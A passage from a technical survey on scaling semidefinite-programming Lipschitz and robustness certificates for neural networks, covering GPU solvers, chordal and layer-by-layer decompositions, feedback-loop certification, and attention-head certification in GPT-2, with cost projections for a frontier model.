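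In November 2026, Aguirre, Monteiro and Sujanani's *A Low-Rank Augmented Lagrangian Frank-Wolfe-Based Method for SDPs with Unbounded Feasible Regions* introduced HALLaR+, which doesn't require the user to guess a limit on the size of the solution. On a program with 8.4 million rows, its GPU version took 44 seconds, compared with 84 for cuHALLaR on the same type of chip. Better algorithms and code alone nearly doubled the speed in 15 months.

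In July 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues presented CARDAL in *A Curvature-Aware Rank-Adaptive Distributed Augmented-Lagrangian Solver for Large-Scale SDPs*. CARDAL can divide the constraints, the columns of F or the separate blocks of a program among several GPUs. Four H100s made it up to four times faster, so in the best case the work divides almost perfectly. Li and colleagues also found CARDAL more robust than earlier low-rank GPU solvers. In the HALLaR+ tests, however, the single-GPU version of CARDAL solved only 14 of 27 standard benchmark programs within a one-hour limit, while cuLoRADS solved 15 and HALLaR+ solved all 27. Most of these programs have fewer than 10,000 rows, so a solver that breaks records on one type of problem can still fail on much smaller problems.

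### How a network's program differs

None of these results involves a neural network. The table compares them with the LipSDP program that DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need for one token, assuming someone had found valid constraints for its activations and attention. It also includes the quadratic assignment problem, which places facilities at locations to minimize the cost of traffic between them.

| Program | Rows | Constraints | Entries in a typical constraint | Final rank | Time |
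|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut, cuLoRADS | 171 million | 171 million | 1 | not stated | 158 seconds |
| Matrix completion, cuHALLaR | 8 million | 320 million | 1 | 3 | 142 seconds |
| Stable set, HALLaR+ | 8.4 million | 96 million | 1 | 2 | 44 seconds |
| Quadratic assignment, HALLaR+ | 160,000 | 160,400 | 400 | 465 | 68 minutes |
| Network, one token | over 1.3 million | 1.3 million | one per incoming weight, often thousands | unknown | not attempted |

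The matrix completion program had over 200 times as many constraints as the network's program, so the number of constraints is not an obstacle. But each constraint in matrix completion fixes a single entry of the matrix, and cuLoRADS saves memory by storing only the entries that the constraints or the objective use. A constraint on a neuron involves every signal that feeds into it, so for a dense network cuLoRADS would have to store about as many entries as there are weights. For a long text, the list of constraints would also repeat the same weights for every token.

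cuHALLaR's input format could avoid that repetition, because users supply routines that multiply by the constraint matrices and don't have to supply the matrices themselves. For a network, such a routine would make one forward and one backward pass through the existing weights for each column of F.

Rank is harder to predict. The quadratic assignment program had 52 times fewer rows than the stable-set program but took 93 times longer. On random assignment problems with 10,000 and 14,400 rows, the final ranks were 141 and 169, the largest that the Barvinok-Pataki theorem allows for that many constraints. The stable-set solution had rank 2, although the theorem allowed almost 14,000.

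A network's program could resemble either. An exact relaxation has a solution of rank one, and the false maximum in the earlier example with arrows has rank two because all the arrows lie in a plane. In the least favorable case, the factor F for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 1,620 columns for one token and 51,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens. For the token, F would take up 17 gigabytes, which fits on one H200. For the text, it would take up about 540 terabytes, the memory of about 3,800 H200s. A large AI company has that many chips, so even the least favorable rank doesn't rule out storing F.

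HALLaR+ also accepts only equality constraints, while LipSDP's constraints are inequalities. Aguirre and colleagues list support for inequalities as future work, along with the non-negative products that make Zhang's relaxation tighter.

### From an approximate solution to a proof

A safety proof needs an upper bound on the output, which comes from the multipliers. A candidate for the matrix of products can't provide one, because the program maximizes the output and any allowed matrix gives a value at or below that maximum. Solvers also return multipliers, but approximate ones usually violate the LMI slightly.

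Take the network relu(x) − relu(x − 1), whose true Lipschitz constant is 1. Suppose a solver stops early and reports L² = 0.98, with both multipliers at 1:

```
[ −0.98   1    1 ]
[   1    −1   −1 ]
[   1    −1   −1 ]
```

The largest eigenvalue should be at most zero, but it is about 0.0134. The error is small, but the reported bound of L ≈ 0.99 is false.

A small correction makes it valid. If the largest eigenvalue is ε, the quadratic form is at most ε times the squared length of the vector of signals, so

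|Δf|² ≤ L²|Δx|² + ε(|Δx|² + |Δz|²)

Neither unit's output can change by more than x does, so |Δz|² is at most 2|Δx|². The corrected value of L² is therefore 0.98 + 3 × 0.0134, or about 1.02, which proves the bound L = 1.01.

LipDiff makes this correction part of its objective. Wang and colleagues multiply the largest eigenvalue by a limit on the squared length of the signals, so every set of multipliers gives a valid bound. They prove that the best such bound equals LipSDP's. Aguirre and colleagues use the same idea in cuHALLaR, which shifts its dual matrix by the smallest eigenvalue at each iteration to keep it positive semidefinite. In general, a shift of ε loosens the bound by ε times the trace of the solution (the sum of its diagonal entries).

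Li and colleagues give a formula that also allows for errors in the other optimality conditions. One of its terms grows with the size of the multipliers, which may be very large when a deep network's program is not strictly feasible.

The correction can be much larger than a solver's reported error suggests. In Max-Cut, all n diagonal entries equal 1, so the trace is n. Han and colleagues divide the eigenvalue error by the sum of the absolute values in the cost matrix, which equals the total weight of the graph's edges if no weight is negative. The correction can therefore be as large as n times the reported error, measured as a share of that total. For the 170-million-row problem, the largest reported error was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which allows a correction of up to 1.9 times the total edge weight. No cut can exceed the total weight, so a bound with that correction would be useless. The actual eigenvalue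 error may be far smaller, but the published figure isn't enough to confirm that.

The 44-second stable-set result is much closer to a usable certificate. The trace in that problem is 1, and HALLaR+ measures its eigenvalue error relative to the optimal value, so at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ the correction changes the answer by about 0.002%.

In a deep network, the limit on the signals can grow with every layer. If each of 61 layers had a norm of 1.5, the limit on |Δz|² would exceed 10²¹ times |Δx|², while double-precision arithmetic carries only about 16 digits. This correction would be useless however long the solver ran. The developer could instead search for multipliers that satisfy the LMI with a margin, which need no correction, or train the network to have smaller norms.

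Apart from rounding error, the Lanczos algorithm never overestimates the largest eigenvalue, so a correction based on its estimate may be too small. The final check therefore needs an exact value or a proven upper bound. Han and colleagues consider it impractical to check the eigenvalue repeatedly on large problems, and their solver does so only when its other errors are small. Only the final check needs high precision, so the search for multipliers can run in faster, less precise arithmetic.

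### Projecting the cost

A dense matrix in double precision takes 8 terabytes at a million rows and 8 exabytes at a billion. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the matrix would take 13.8 terabytes for one token, which is the memory of 97 H200 chips, and 13.8 exabytes for 1,000 tokens (a page or two of text), which is the memory of 97 million. In a feedforward network, only the blocks for neighboring layers are nonzero, which would leave about 5% of the entries if there were 61 equal layers. Storing those entries for 1,000 tokens would still take almost 5 million chips, so any method that stores the matrix is out of reach for text of that length.

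The exponent affects running time more than the hardware does. The table shows how much the work grows, starting from today's practical limit of 10,000 neurons. The figures in years assume that computing speed doubles every two years, the pace Gordon Moore forecast in 1975 for the number of transistors on a chip.

| Work grows as | One token, 1.31 million units | Years | 1,000 tokens, 1.31 billion units | Years |
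|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 131 times | 14 | 131,000 times | 34 |
| n² | 17,000 times | 28 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ times | 68 |
| n³ | 2.3 million times | 42 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ times | 102 |
| n⁶ | 5 × 10¹² times | 84 | 5 × 10³⁰ times | 204 |

In round numbers, going from 10,000 neurons to a million multiplies the work by 100 for a linear method and by a million for a cubic one. For a billion neurons, the factors are 10⁵ and 10¹⁵. If hardware performance doubles every two years, switching from a cubic to a linear method saves 68 years of hardware progress for the longer text, so a new algorithm could matter more than several generations of chips. That rate may be too optimistic for double-precision arithmetic, because AI training mostly uses lower precision and chip designers have less reason to improve double precision.

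The table holds the number of chips and the running time fixed. If the work divided perfectly, a company that used 100,000 chips instead of one would immediately gain almost 17 doublings, which would otherwise take 33 years. That would nearly close the gap for a linear method on 1,000 tokens, but would leave a gap of 69 years for a cubic method.

The starting point of 10,000 neurons also reflects current software more than hardware limits. Aguirre and colleagues list an H200 at about 34 trillion double-precision operations per second, compared with 2 trillion for the two-processor server they used. Factoring a dense n × n matrix takes about n³/3 operations, which for one token would take an H200 about six hours. An interior-point solver needs many such factorizations, but a cluster could perform them today. For 1,000 tokens, a single factorization would take one H200 about 700,000 years,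 or 100,000 of them about seven years.

A method like LipDiff looks much more feasible on the same text. Multiplying its matrix by a vector takes two operations per active weight in each direction through the network. With 49 billion active weights, that is about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If the search takes 2,000 gradient steps, as in the runs that Wang and colleagues plotted, and each step takes 100 of these multiplications, the total for 1,000 tokens is 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or two weeks of work for one H200. Storing the model's 1.6 trillion weights at 8 bytes each would take the memory of 90 H200s, which together could finish the search in a few hours.

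This estimate optimistically assumes that a frontier model needs no more steps than a network with 20,000 units. Under the worst-case guarantee for HALLaR+, the number of eigenvector computations can grow with the inverse square of the error, so each extra digit of accuracy can take 100 times as many. If a similar rule held here and the larger network needed three more digits, the two-week computation would take about 37,000 years on one chip, or four and a half months on 100,000. Solvers usually need far fewer steps than their guarantees allow, but nobody has measured how the number of steps grows for networks anywhere near this size.

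Computing power alone therefore doesn't rule out a frontier-scale search for multipliers. But a faster solver can't tighten the relaxation or supply the missing constraints for attention and for DeepSeek's activation functions. Even for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, Wang and colleagues divided the network into parts instead of running LipDiff on the whole, then multiplied the bounds. The result was 73% below the product of layer norms.

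## Whether splitting a certificate keeps it useful

Certifying the parts of a network separately and multiplying the bounds, as LipDiff does for AlexNet, ignores how the signals from one part enter the next. Other methods split the LipSDP inequality itself. Chordal decomposition replaces the large matrix with smaller overlapping ones and proves exactly the same bound, but the computation still grows with depth. ECLipsE works through the network one layer at a time and passes only one matrix forward, so its memory use does not depend on depth, but its bound is slightly looser. In September 2026, a method built on such layer-by-layer recursions certified feedback loops containing networks with 5,000 layers, though each layer had only 50 neurons. Splitting also does not remove the looseness that LipSDP already has on ordinarily trained networks.

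### Chordal decomposition

Chordal decomposition exploits the zero blocks that the LipSDP matrix has between layers that are not neighbors. A matrix with one row for each of three layers shows how this works:

```
[  2  −1   0 ]
[ −1   m  −1 ]
[  0  −1   2 ]
```

The matrix with rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, m, −1) and (0, −1, 2) is positive semidefinite exactly when m is at least 1. Because its corner entries are zero, we can write it as the sum of two smaller matrices that overlap only in the middle entry. One has rows (2, −1) and (−1, a), and the other has rows (m − a, −1) and (−1, 2). They are both positive semidefinite when a and m − a are each at least ½. We can choose such an a exactly when m is at least 1, so the split certificate works for every m for which the full matrix is positive semidefinite.

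Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, review the general theorem. A matrix's graph has a point for each row and a line between two points if the off-diagonal entry they share may be nonzero. The graph is chordal if every ring of four or more points has a line cutting across it. A matrix with a chordal graph is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller positive semidefinite matrices, one for each group of points that all connect to one another and that no other point can join.

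In a layered network, these groups are pairs of neighboring layers. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to split LipSDP and proves that the best bound stays the same. For a network with 60 layers of 50 neurons, the split replaces a matrix with about 3,000 rows with about 60 blocks of at most 100 rows each.

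The solver still has to solve for all the blocks together, because neighboring blocks share entries, and equations require those entries to add up to the right total. More layers mean more blocks and more of these equations. On random networks with 5 to 50 layers of 10 to 50 neurons, the split program was much faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers. On networks with 10 layers or fewer it was sometimes slower, probably because the extra equations added more time than splitting saved.

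Xue and colleagues also reported that constraints on pairs of nearby units made the bounds at least ten times tighter. But Pauli and colleagues disproved these constraints, and Xue and colleagues accept in a later footnote that only the version without them is valid in general.

### Passing one matrix from layer to layer

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, eliminate one layer at a time. The network relu(x) − relu(x − 1) shows a single step. Both units receive the same change Δx. Write s for the sum of the changes in their outputs and d for the difference, which is also the change in the network's output. Give both slope constraints the same multiplier λ and subtract them from Δx²:

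Δx² ≥ Δx² − λΔz₁(Δx − Δz₁) − λΔz₂(Δx − Δz₂)

Completing the square turns the right side into

(Δx − λs/2)² + (λ/2)d² + (λ/2 − λ²/4)s²

The first square is never negative, so we can drop it:

Δx² ≥ (λ/2)d² + (λ/2 − λ²/4)s²

The right side now contains only the outputs of the layer, and its coefficients form the matrix that the method passes on. For a layer with weights W and a diagonal matrix of multipliers Λ, the general rule is

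M_new = Λ − ¼ΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛ

where M comes from the previous layer and is the identity at the input. At every layer, the changes in the outputs satisfy ΔzᵀMΔz ≤ |Δx|², with Δx the change in the network's input.

This split is also exact. The multipliers satisfy the LipSDP inequality if and only if every matrix in the chain is positive definite and the last one also passes a test involving the output weights. The loss in tightness comes from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. In the example, λ = 1 gives Δx² ≥ ½d² + ¼s², which proves a Lipschitz bound of √2. λ = 2 gives Δx² ≥ d², which proves a bound of 1, the true constant. For comparison, the product of layer norms is 2.

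A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a formula that gives λ = 1 here. This value maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of the new matrix, but the formula doesn't account for how the next layer uses d and s. ECLipsE-Fast's bound is never worse than the product of layer norms, because keeping only the smallest eigenvalue at each layer would already give that product. ECLipsE itself solves a small SDP that includes the next layer's weights, and in this example it can get as close to λ = 2 as the solver's precision allows.

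Looking only one layer ahead can still give a looser bound than LipSDP. Suppose the next layer has two ReLUs, one receiving s and the other d, and the output uses only the one receiving d. ECLipsE sets λ without using the output weights, so it treats s and d as equally important, sets λ = 1 and gives a bound of √2. LipSDP takes the output weights into account from the start and still proves a bound of 1.

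In practice, this short-sightedness loosens the bound only slightly. Xu and Sivaranjani tested random networks with 2 to 100 layers of 20 to 100 neurons. Wherever LipSDP finished within 15 minutes, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% higher. With 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP took five minutes for 20 layers and exceeded the time limit with 30 layers. ECLipsE handled 100 layers in under three minutes, and ECLipsE-Fast took 0.14 seconds.

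*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* later added other formulas for the multipliers. One of them, ECLipsE-GC, is based on the same row-sum argument as the SLL layers of Araujo and colleagues. These variants often give tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast and use about as little memory.

### Feedback loops with 5,000-layer networks

In a control system, the inequality also has to cover the plant (the machine or process under control) and any unmodeled parts. Wang and colleagues split this larger inequality in their September 2026 paper on feedback loops, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. They summarize the whole network by one quadratic inequality between the change in its input and the change in its output. For a single input x and output z, it has the form

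aΔx² + 2bΔxΔz + cΔz² ≤ 0

A small-gain test uses the special case a = −L², b = 0 and c = 1, which ignores whether Δx and Δz have the same sign. The slope constraint of a ReLU, Δz² − ΔxΔz ≤ 0, has b = −½. This cross term let the quadratic constraint prove that the loop xₖ₊₁ = ½xₖ − relu(xₖ) converges when the small-gain test failed.

The full inequality holds exactly when some summary satisfies one inequality for the network and another for the rest of the loop. Wang and colleagues search for such a summary with approximate block coordinate descent (ABCD). ABCD starts with a guess for the input term, which corresponds to a, and runs a Lipschitz method such as ECLipsE on every layer except the last. It then solves a small LMI for the other terms, the last layer's multipliers and the certificate for the plant. If this fails, ABCD holds those terms fixed, improves the input term and tries again.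 After ten failed rounds it returns "unknown", because a certificate may still exist.

The tests measured how strongly a loop amplifies disturbances. A gain bound of g means that if two runs start from the same state, the squared difference between their outputs, summed over time, is at most g² times the same sum for their disturbances. The two synthetic plants had one and five states, and each had an unmodeled part described by two integral quadratic constraints.

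On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the full program solved loops with 60 layers of 50 neurons and ran out of memory at 80 layers. A chordal version of the program also failed at that depth. ABCD reached 5,000 layers, or 250,000 neurons.

| Loop | Lipschitz method used | Full program | ABCD | Small-gain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-state plant, 60 layers | LipDiff | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
| One-state plant, 60 layers | ECLipsE-GC | 6.41 | 7.03 | 8.11 |
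| One-state plant, 5,000 layers | ECLipsE-GC | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five-state plant, 60 layers | LipDiff | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| Five-state plant, 60 layers | ECLipsE-GC | 7.68 | 8.54 | 10.73 |
| Five-state plant, 5,000 layers | ECLipsE-GC | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking | LipDiff | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

ABCD with LipDiff gave bounds within 1% of the full program's on both synthetic plants at 60 layers, while the small-gain bounds were 11% and 20% too high. At 5,000 layers, LipDiff ran out of memory and ECLipsE took more than an hour, so only the closed-form variants finished. Nobody knows how far the bound of 6.92 is from the one the full program would give.

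Wang and colleagues describe only the docking loop as containing a trained network. In this loop, a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another under a standard linear controller, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 tanh units adds a correction. Each thruster may be off by up to 5%. ABCD's bound was 7% above the full program's, and the small-gain test's was 56% above. With ECLipsE-GC, the bounds rose to 1.46 and 2.08.

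Part of ABCD's advantage may come from how the group set up the small-gain test. They fixed the weight on the network's constraint at 1, whereas ABCD lets the solver choose it. Doing the same in the small-gain test could lower its bound and would never raise it.

Wang and colleagues do not say how they generated the synthetic networks' weights, but their results constrain those weights. The one-state plant multiplies its state by −0.5 and adds the sum of the network's 50 outputs. If the network has a Lipschitz bound of L, that sum can change by up to √50 · L times the change in the state. The small-gain test must cover the case where this change adds to the one from the plant's own term, so it can succeed only if 0.5 + √50 · L is below 1, which requires L to be below 0.071. The test succeeded for the 5,000-layer network, so that network shrinks every difference between two inputs to less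 than a fourteenth of its size. Such a network has little influence on the loop, which makes the loop easier to certify.

Even the full certificate proves only that two runs of a loop approach each other, not that they settle. Wang and colleagues give the example xₖ₊₁ = (0.5 + βₖ)xₖ + b, where βₖ alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. With b = 1, every run ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. But if one run settles, the certificate implies that all the others settle at the same point.

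### Wide layers

The ABCD result supports the optimistic view on depth. Its 250,000 neurons are about a fifth of the number that DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses for one token, and four times as many as in the largest SDP-CROWN network. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's neurons are arranged very differently, in only 61 layers with 21,504 active units each per token. A text of 1,000 tokens makes each layer about 21.5 million units wide.

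Splitting a certificate by layer does not make the layers themselves smaller. The LMI that remains in ABCD grows with the width of the last two layers. In the synthetic tests, this LMI had about 100 rows plus a few for the plant. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the LMI would have about 43,000 rows for one token and 43 million for 1,000 tokens, if the model were a plain chain of layers.

Xu and Sivaranjani estimate running times with a general formula for LMIs that does not exploit zeros in the matrix. For n layers of w neurons, the estimates are proportional to n⁴w⁴ for LipSDP, nw⁴ for ECLipsE and nw³ for ECLipsE-Fast. In their tests on random 50-layer networks, tightness also depended on width. The table gives each bound as a share of the product of layer norms.

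| Neurons per layer | ECLipsE bound | ECLipsE time | ECLipsE-Fast bound | ECLipsE-Fast time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 17 seconds | 62% | under 0.01 seconds |
| 100 | 72% | 102 seconds | 85% | 0.1 seconds |
| 200 | 77% | 23 minutes | 88% | 0.6 seconds |
| 300 | not finished | over 30 minutes | 90% | 1.3 seconds |
| 1,000 | not reported | not reported | 91% | 16 seconds |

As layers get wider, the search for multipliers takes longer and improves less on the simple product. At 1,000 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Fast lowers the bound by only 9% over the whole network. Trained weights may behave differently, because training gives them structure that random weights lack.

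For a frontier model, working layer by layer would still take far less computation. For a text of 1,000 tokens, an H200 chip would need about 190 years to factor 61 matrices that are each one layer wide, compared with 700,000 years for the full LipSDP matrix. With 100,000 chips, factoring the 61 matrices would take less than a day. Each matrix would fill 3.7 petabytes, the memory of about 26,000 H200s, so only a company with a very large cluster could attempt this. These times assume one factorization per layer, which is the minimum that the recursion needs.

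The estimate also assumes the model is a plain chain of layers with valid constraints for every part. Transformers have residual connections, which Xu and Sivaranjani leave to future work.

Chordal decomposition can't divide a wide layer further, because a dense layer has no zeros to exploit. As an alternative for dense matrices, Zheng and colleagues describe factor-width decomposition, which requires the matrix to be a sum of positive semidefinite pieces that each involve only a few variables. This takes much less computation but excludes some valid certificates. For example, (x + y + z)² is never negative, but it is not a sum of never-negative quadratic forms in two variables each. If it were, the form in x and y would have to be zero whenever x + y + z = 0. Setting z = −x − y satisfies that condition for any x and y, so the form would be zero everywhere. The same applies to the other pairs.

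### How bounds grow with depth in ordinary networks

No way of splitting LipSDP can prove a better bound than LipSDP itself, and that bound can be useless. Kuang and colleagues give a simple example with y = relu(1000x) and z = relu(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0 and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The product of layer norms is 1,000,000, and LipSDP's bound is no lower because its constraints allow both units to be on at once.

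Errors like this multiply from layer to layer. Kuang and colleagues cite published cases in which the product of norms was from 100 to more than 10²⁰ times too large. LipSDP reduces the growth but does not stop it, partly because it ignores biases. The evidence that its error can grow exponentially with depth comes from constructed examples, and the paper does not measure the growth in trained networks.

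For the final bound on a 61-layer frontier model to be at most ten times too large, such errors must inflate the bound by less than 4% per layer on average.

Kuang and colleagues also bounded an ordinarily trained digit classifier with three layers of weights and 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The product of its layer norms was 26.78, and ECLipsE lowered the bound to 17.88. The average factor per layer was about 3.0 for the product and 2.6 for ECLipsE. With the same factors, the bounds for 61 layers would be about 10²⁹ and 10²⁵. Deeper networks may well have smaller norms, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how little a one-third improvement over three layers would help at that depth.

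More than half of that improvement does not require an SDP. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU and halving the weights on its output leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the layer norms. Kuang and colleagues searched for good scale factors and lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for ECLipsE. When they trained with an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the gap between the rescaled product and the semidefinite bound almost disappeared.

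The networks in the depth tests avoided this growth because Xu and Sivaranjani scaled each random layer to a norm between 0.4 and 1.8, to keep the Lipschitz constant from becoming too large or too small. The geometric mean of norms drawn evenly from that range is about 1.02, so the product stayed between 0.002 and 261 in networks with up to 100 layers. In a network with 5,000 layers, a geometric mean of 1.02 would give a product of about 10⁴³, and 0.98 would give about 10⁻⁴⁴.

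The pessimists' objection therefore still applies to existing models. A company could compute a bound layer by layer for a deep network trained in the ordinary way, but the bound would probably be too large to guarantee anything. The optimists propose controlling the bound during training, for example with layers that satisfy the inequality by design. Splitting would then be useful for loops like the docking example, where the small-gain test discards information about how the network and the plant interact.

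## Whether attention can be certified

Layer-by-layer methods certify chains of weight matrices and activation functions. Transformers also contain attention, whose standard form has no Lipschitz bound that holds for every input. Certifying a transformer therefore requires restricting either the inputs or the architecture. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) restricts the inputs and certifies every attention head of GPT-2 small, one at a time, against small perturbations. Nobody has yet combined such certificates into one for a whole language model. Other researchers have replaced standard attention with versions that have a known bound, but their certificates remain weaker than those for image classifiers without attention.

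### What an attention head computes

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, the token's query, key and value. To update one token, the head takes the inner product of that token's query with the key of each token it can use. This gives one score sⱼ per token. The softmax then raises e to each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values vⱼ with these weights:

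output = Σ e^(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ e^(sⱼ)

Suppose there are three tokens, the numbers x, R and −R, each serving as its own query, key and value. For the query x, the scores are x², xR and −xR. At x = 0, all the scores are zero and the output is the average of the three numbers, 0. With R = 10, raising x to 0.1 changes the output to about 5.8, or 58 times the change in x. With R = 100, raising x to 0.01 changes the output to about 57.5, more than 5,700 times the change in x. The slope of the output at x = 0 is (2R² + 1)/3, which grows without limit as R increases.

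Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that no nontrivial dot-product attention layer has a global Lipschitz bound. When a token is zero, the slope of its output includes the variance of the tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not bound the slope. Therefore, no choice of multipliers can certify a global Lipschitz bound for such a layer.

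A bound does exist once the inputs are limited. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is not a significant limitation in practice, since a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. But the bound can still be too large to use. Luo and colleagues give a formula for n tokens whose vectors have length at most r:

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² r⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

V is the value matrix, and A is the product of the query and key matrices divided by the square root of the head's width. In GPT-2 small, the vectors have 768 entries and the heads are 64 wide. Normalization before each attention step gives every vector a length of about √768, or 28, apart from a learned rescaling. If all three weight matrices have norm 1, the bound for 1,000 tokens is about 10,500. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) obtains a finite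 bound for a whole transformer by multiplying the bounds of its layers. For twelve attention layers with a bound of 10,500 each, the product would be about 10⁴⁸.

The formula comes from *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023), which shows that the bound grows with the square root of the text's length. On real text, the paper reports slower growth, close to the fourth root. Some of this growth reflects real sensitivity. If all n tokens give their full weight to one token, moving that token by 1 moves all n outputs by 1, and the combined change has length √n. The argument that lets one inequality cover a feedforward network for a text of any length therefore does not carry over to attention.

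### The product of query and key

Ataei considers a single attention head with fixed weights, lets each token vary within a ball or a box, and asks how large the output can become in a chosen direction. The softmax is not the obstacle. When the scores change, the absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest score changes, however many tokens there are. If the values are fixed and each score can vary independently within an interval, sorting the values is enough to find the exact worst case.

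The difficulty comes from multiplying a query by a key when both can vary. Suppose two tokens u and w have entries between −1 and 1, and their score is uᵀQw for some matrix Q. The score is largest at some combination of 1s and −1s, so finding the maximum means finding the best combination. Ataei builds Q from a graph so that the best combination solves Max-Cut. Certification is therefore NP-hard even with only two tokens.

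Approximation can be hard too. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always approximate the output to within 1/200 of its range when the score can vary over a range of between 1.12 and 2. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better estimate of even the largest score alone than a semidefinite relaxation does.

These proofs require the tokens to vary in boxes. For two tokens in balls centered at zero, the largest score is easy to compute because it equals the spectral norm of Q times the two radii. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls with more tokens or with values that vary. The GPT-2 tests use balls, so the hardness results do not apply directly to them.

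If the query is fixed, the problem separates into one small problem per token. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ e^(sⱼ)(vⱼ − λ) > 0

Each term now depends on only one token, so we can maximize the terms separately and then search for the λ at which their total is zero. Suppose one token has score 0 and value 0, while another has score u and value 1 − u, with u between −1 and 1. The second token's term, e^u(1 − u − λ), is largest at u = −λ, where it equals e^(−λ). The total is zero when e^(−λ) = λ, which gives the exact worst case, about 0.567. Bounding the weight and the value separately gives a much looser bound of 1.46, because it multiplies the second token's largest weight, 0.731, by its largest value, 2, even though they occur at different u.

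The same method can certify replacements from a list, such as synonyms, even when the query token can change. If each of 20 words has ten candidates, there are 10²⁰ possible texts, but only ten fixed-query problems to solve, one for each candidate query token. This works for word substitutions only in the first layer, because in later layers each token's vector already depends on many words.

### A relaxation with second-order accuracy

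When the query varies, Ataei uses a relaxation similar to that of Raghunathan and colleagues. The unknown is a matrix of pairwise products among all the token perturbations and attention weights. The scores and the output are linear in these products, because each score is a query times a key and the output is the weights times the values. As in the earlier relaxation, the program drops the condition that the matrix have rank one.

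The program also has to represent the softmax. Each weight a equals e^t, where t is the token's score minus a quantity shared by all tokens. The region above the exponential curve is convex, so the program can impose a ≥ e^t exactly. It replaces a ≤ e^t with the weaker requirement that a lie on or below the straight line joining the curve's endpoints over the range of t. If that range has width w, the line is above the curve by at most w²/8 times the largest possible weight, which is 0.5% of that weight for w = 0.2 and 0.125% for w = 0.1.

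Halving a small perturbation therefore reduces this error to about a quarter. Ataei proves that the error of the whole relaxation shrinks at the same rate, and calls this second-order accuracy. The change in the output only halves, so the error becomes a smaller share of that change as the perturbation shrinks. When a certificate bounds weights and values separately, its error can remain a fixed share of the change, however small the perturbation. Ataei also gives an example in which the relaxation's error shrinks no faster than second order, so a better proof could not improve the rate.

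The program has no strictly feasible point, a defect Ueda and colleagues also found in programs for deep ReLU networks. The solver can also stop at a value slightly too low to be a valid bound. In a preliminary run on artificial heads, this produced 230 invalid values in 60,154 problems. Ataei corrects for this error with an eigenvalue term, as LipDiff does. On GPT-2, the correction typically raised the bound by only about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

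### Tests on GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Ataei ran all 144 heads on five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens and certified the update of the fifth, ninth or thirteenth token, where a head could use only that token and the ones before it. Every token, including the query, could move by 0.1% to 2% of the length of its normalized vector.

The table compares four certificates at the fifth position. CROWN and α-CROWN are bound-propagation methods, and the greedy certificate bounds weights and values separately. Each percentage is the median gap between the bound and the best attack found, as a share of the output's possible range.

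| Perturbation | CROWN | α-CROWN | Greedy certificate | Semidefinite relaxation | Typical advantage over CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.9% | 8 times |
| 0.2% | 19% | 16% | 21% | 1.9% | 9 times |
| 0.5% | 64% | 53% | 23% | 4.8% | 12 times |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 27% | 9.8% | 22 times |

In separate tests with a fixed query, where the exact worst case was available, the semidefinite bound was about four times tighter than the CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. It was tighter than both in all 5,760 comparisons.

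The semidefinite relaxation took much longer than CROWN. With a varying query, CROWN needed at most 0.02 seconds per head, while the relaxation took a median of 22 seconds for 5 tokens, 115 seconds for 9 and 382 seconds for 13, on four processor threads. Certifying all 144 heads one after another at the thirteenth position would take about 15 hours. The relaxation's time grew roughly with the cube of the number of tokens. At that rate, certifying one head for 1,000 tokens would take more than five years.

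Ataei describes a sparser relaxation that uses a matrix of at most 386 rows for each token, so its size grows only linearly with the length of the text. The proof of second-order accuracy still holds, but nobody has measured how much accuracy the sparser relaxation loses. The greedy certificate can already handle long texts, taking 1.4 seconds for a million tokens once it has limits on the scores and values.

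The perturbations in these tests are tiny. GPT-2's attention scores are so sensitive that the second-order theory is informative only when tokens move by less than about 0.4% of their length. Of the test cases at 1%, 94% were in a range where every method had given loose bounds on artificial heads. Splitting the inputs into cases, with 24 solves per head, reduced the median gap at 1% from 8.7% to 2.0%. But replacing one word with another would usually move the vector by much more than 2% of its length.

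Ataei certified individual attention heads in GPT-2, not the whole model. Each certificate covers one head, one position and one direction of the output, and assumes the tokens can move independently. It does not cover the normalization before the head, the feedforward networks or how changes in one layer pass into the next.

### Attention with a built-in bound

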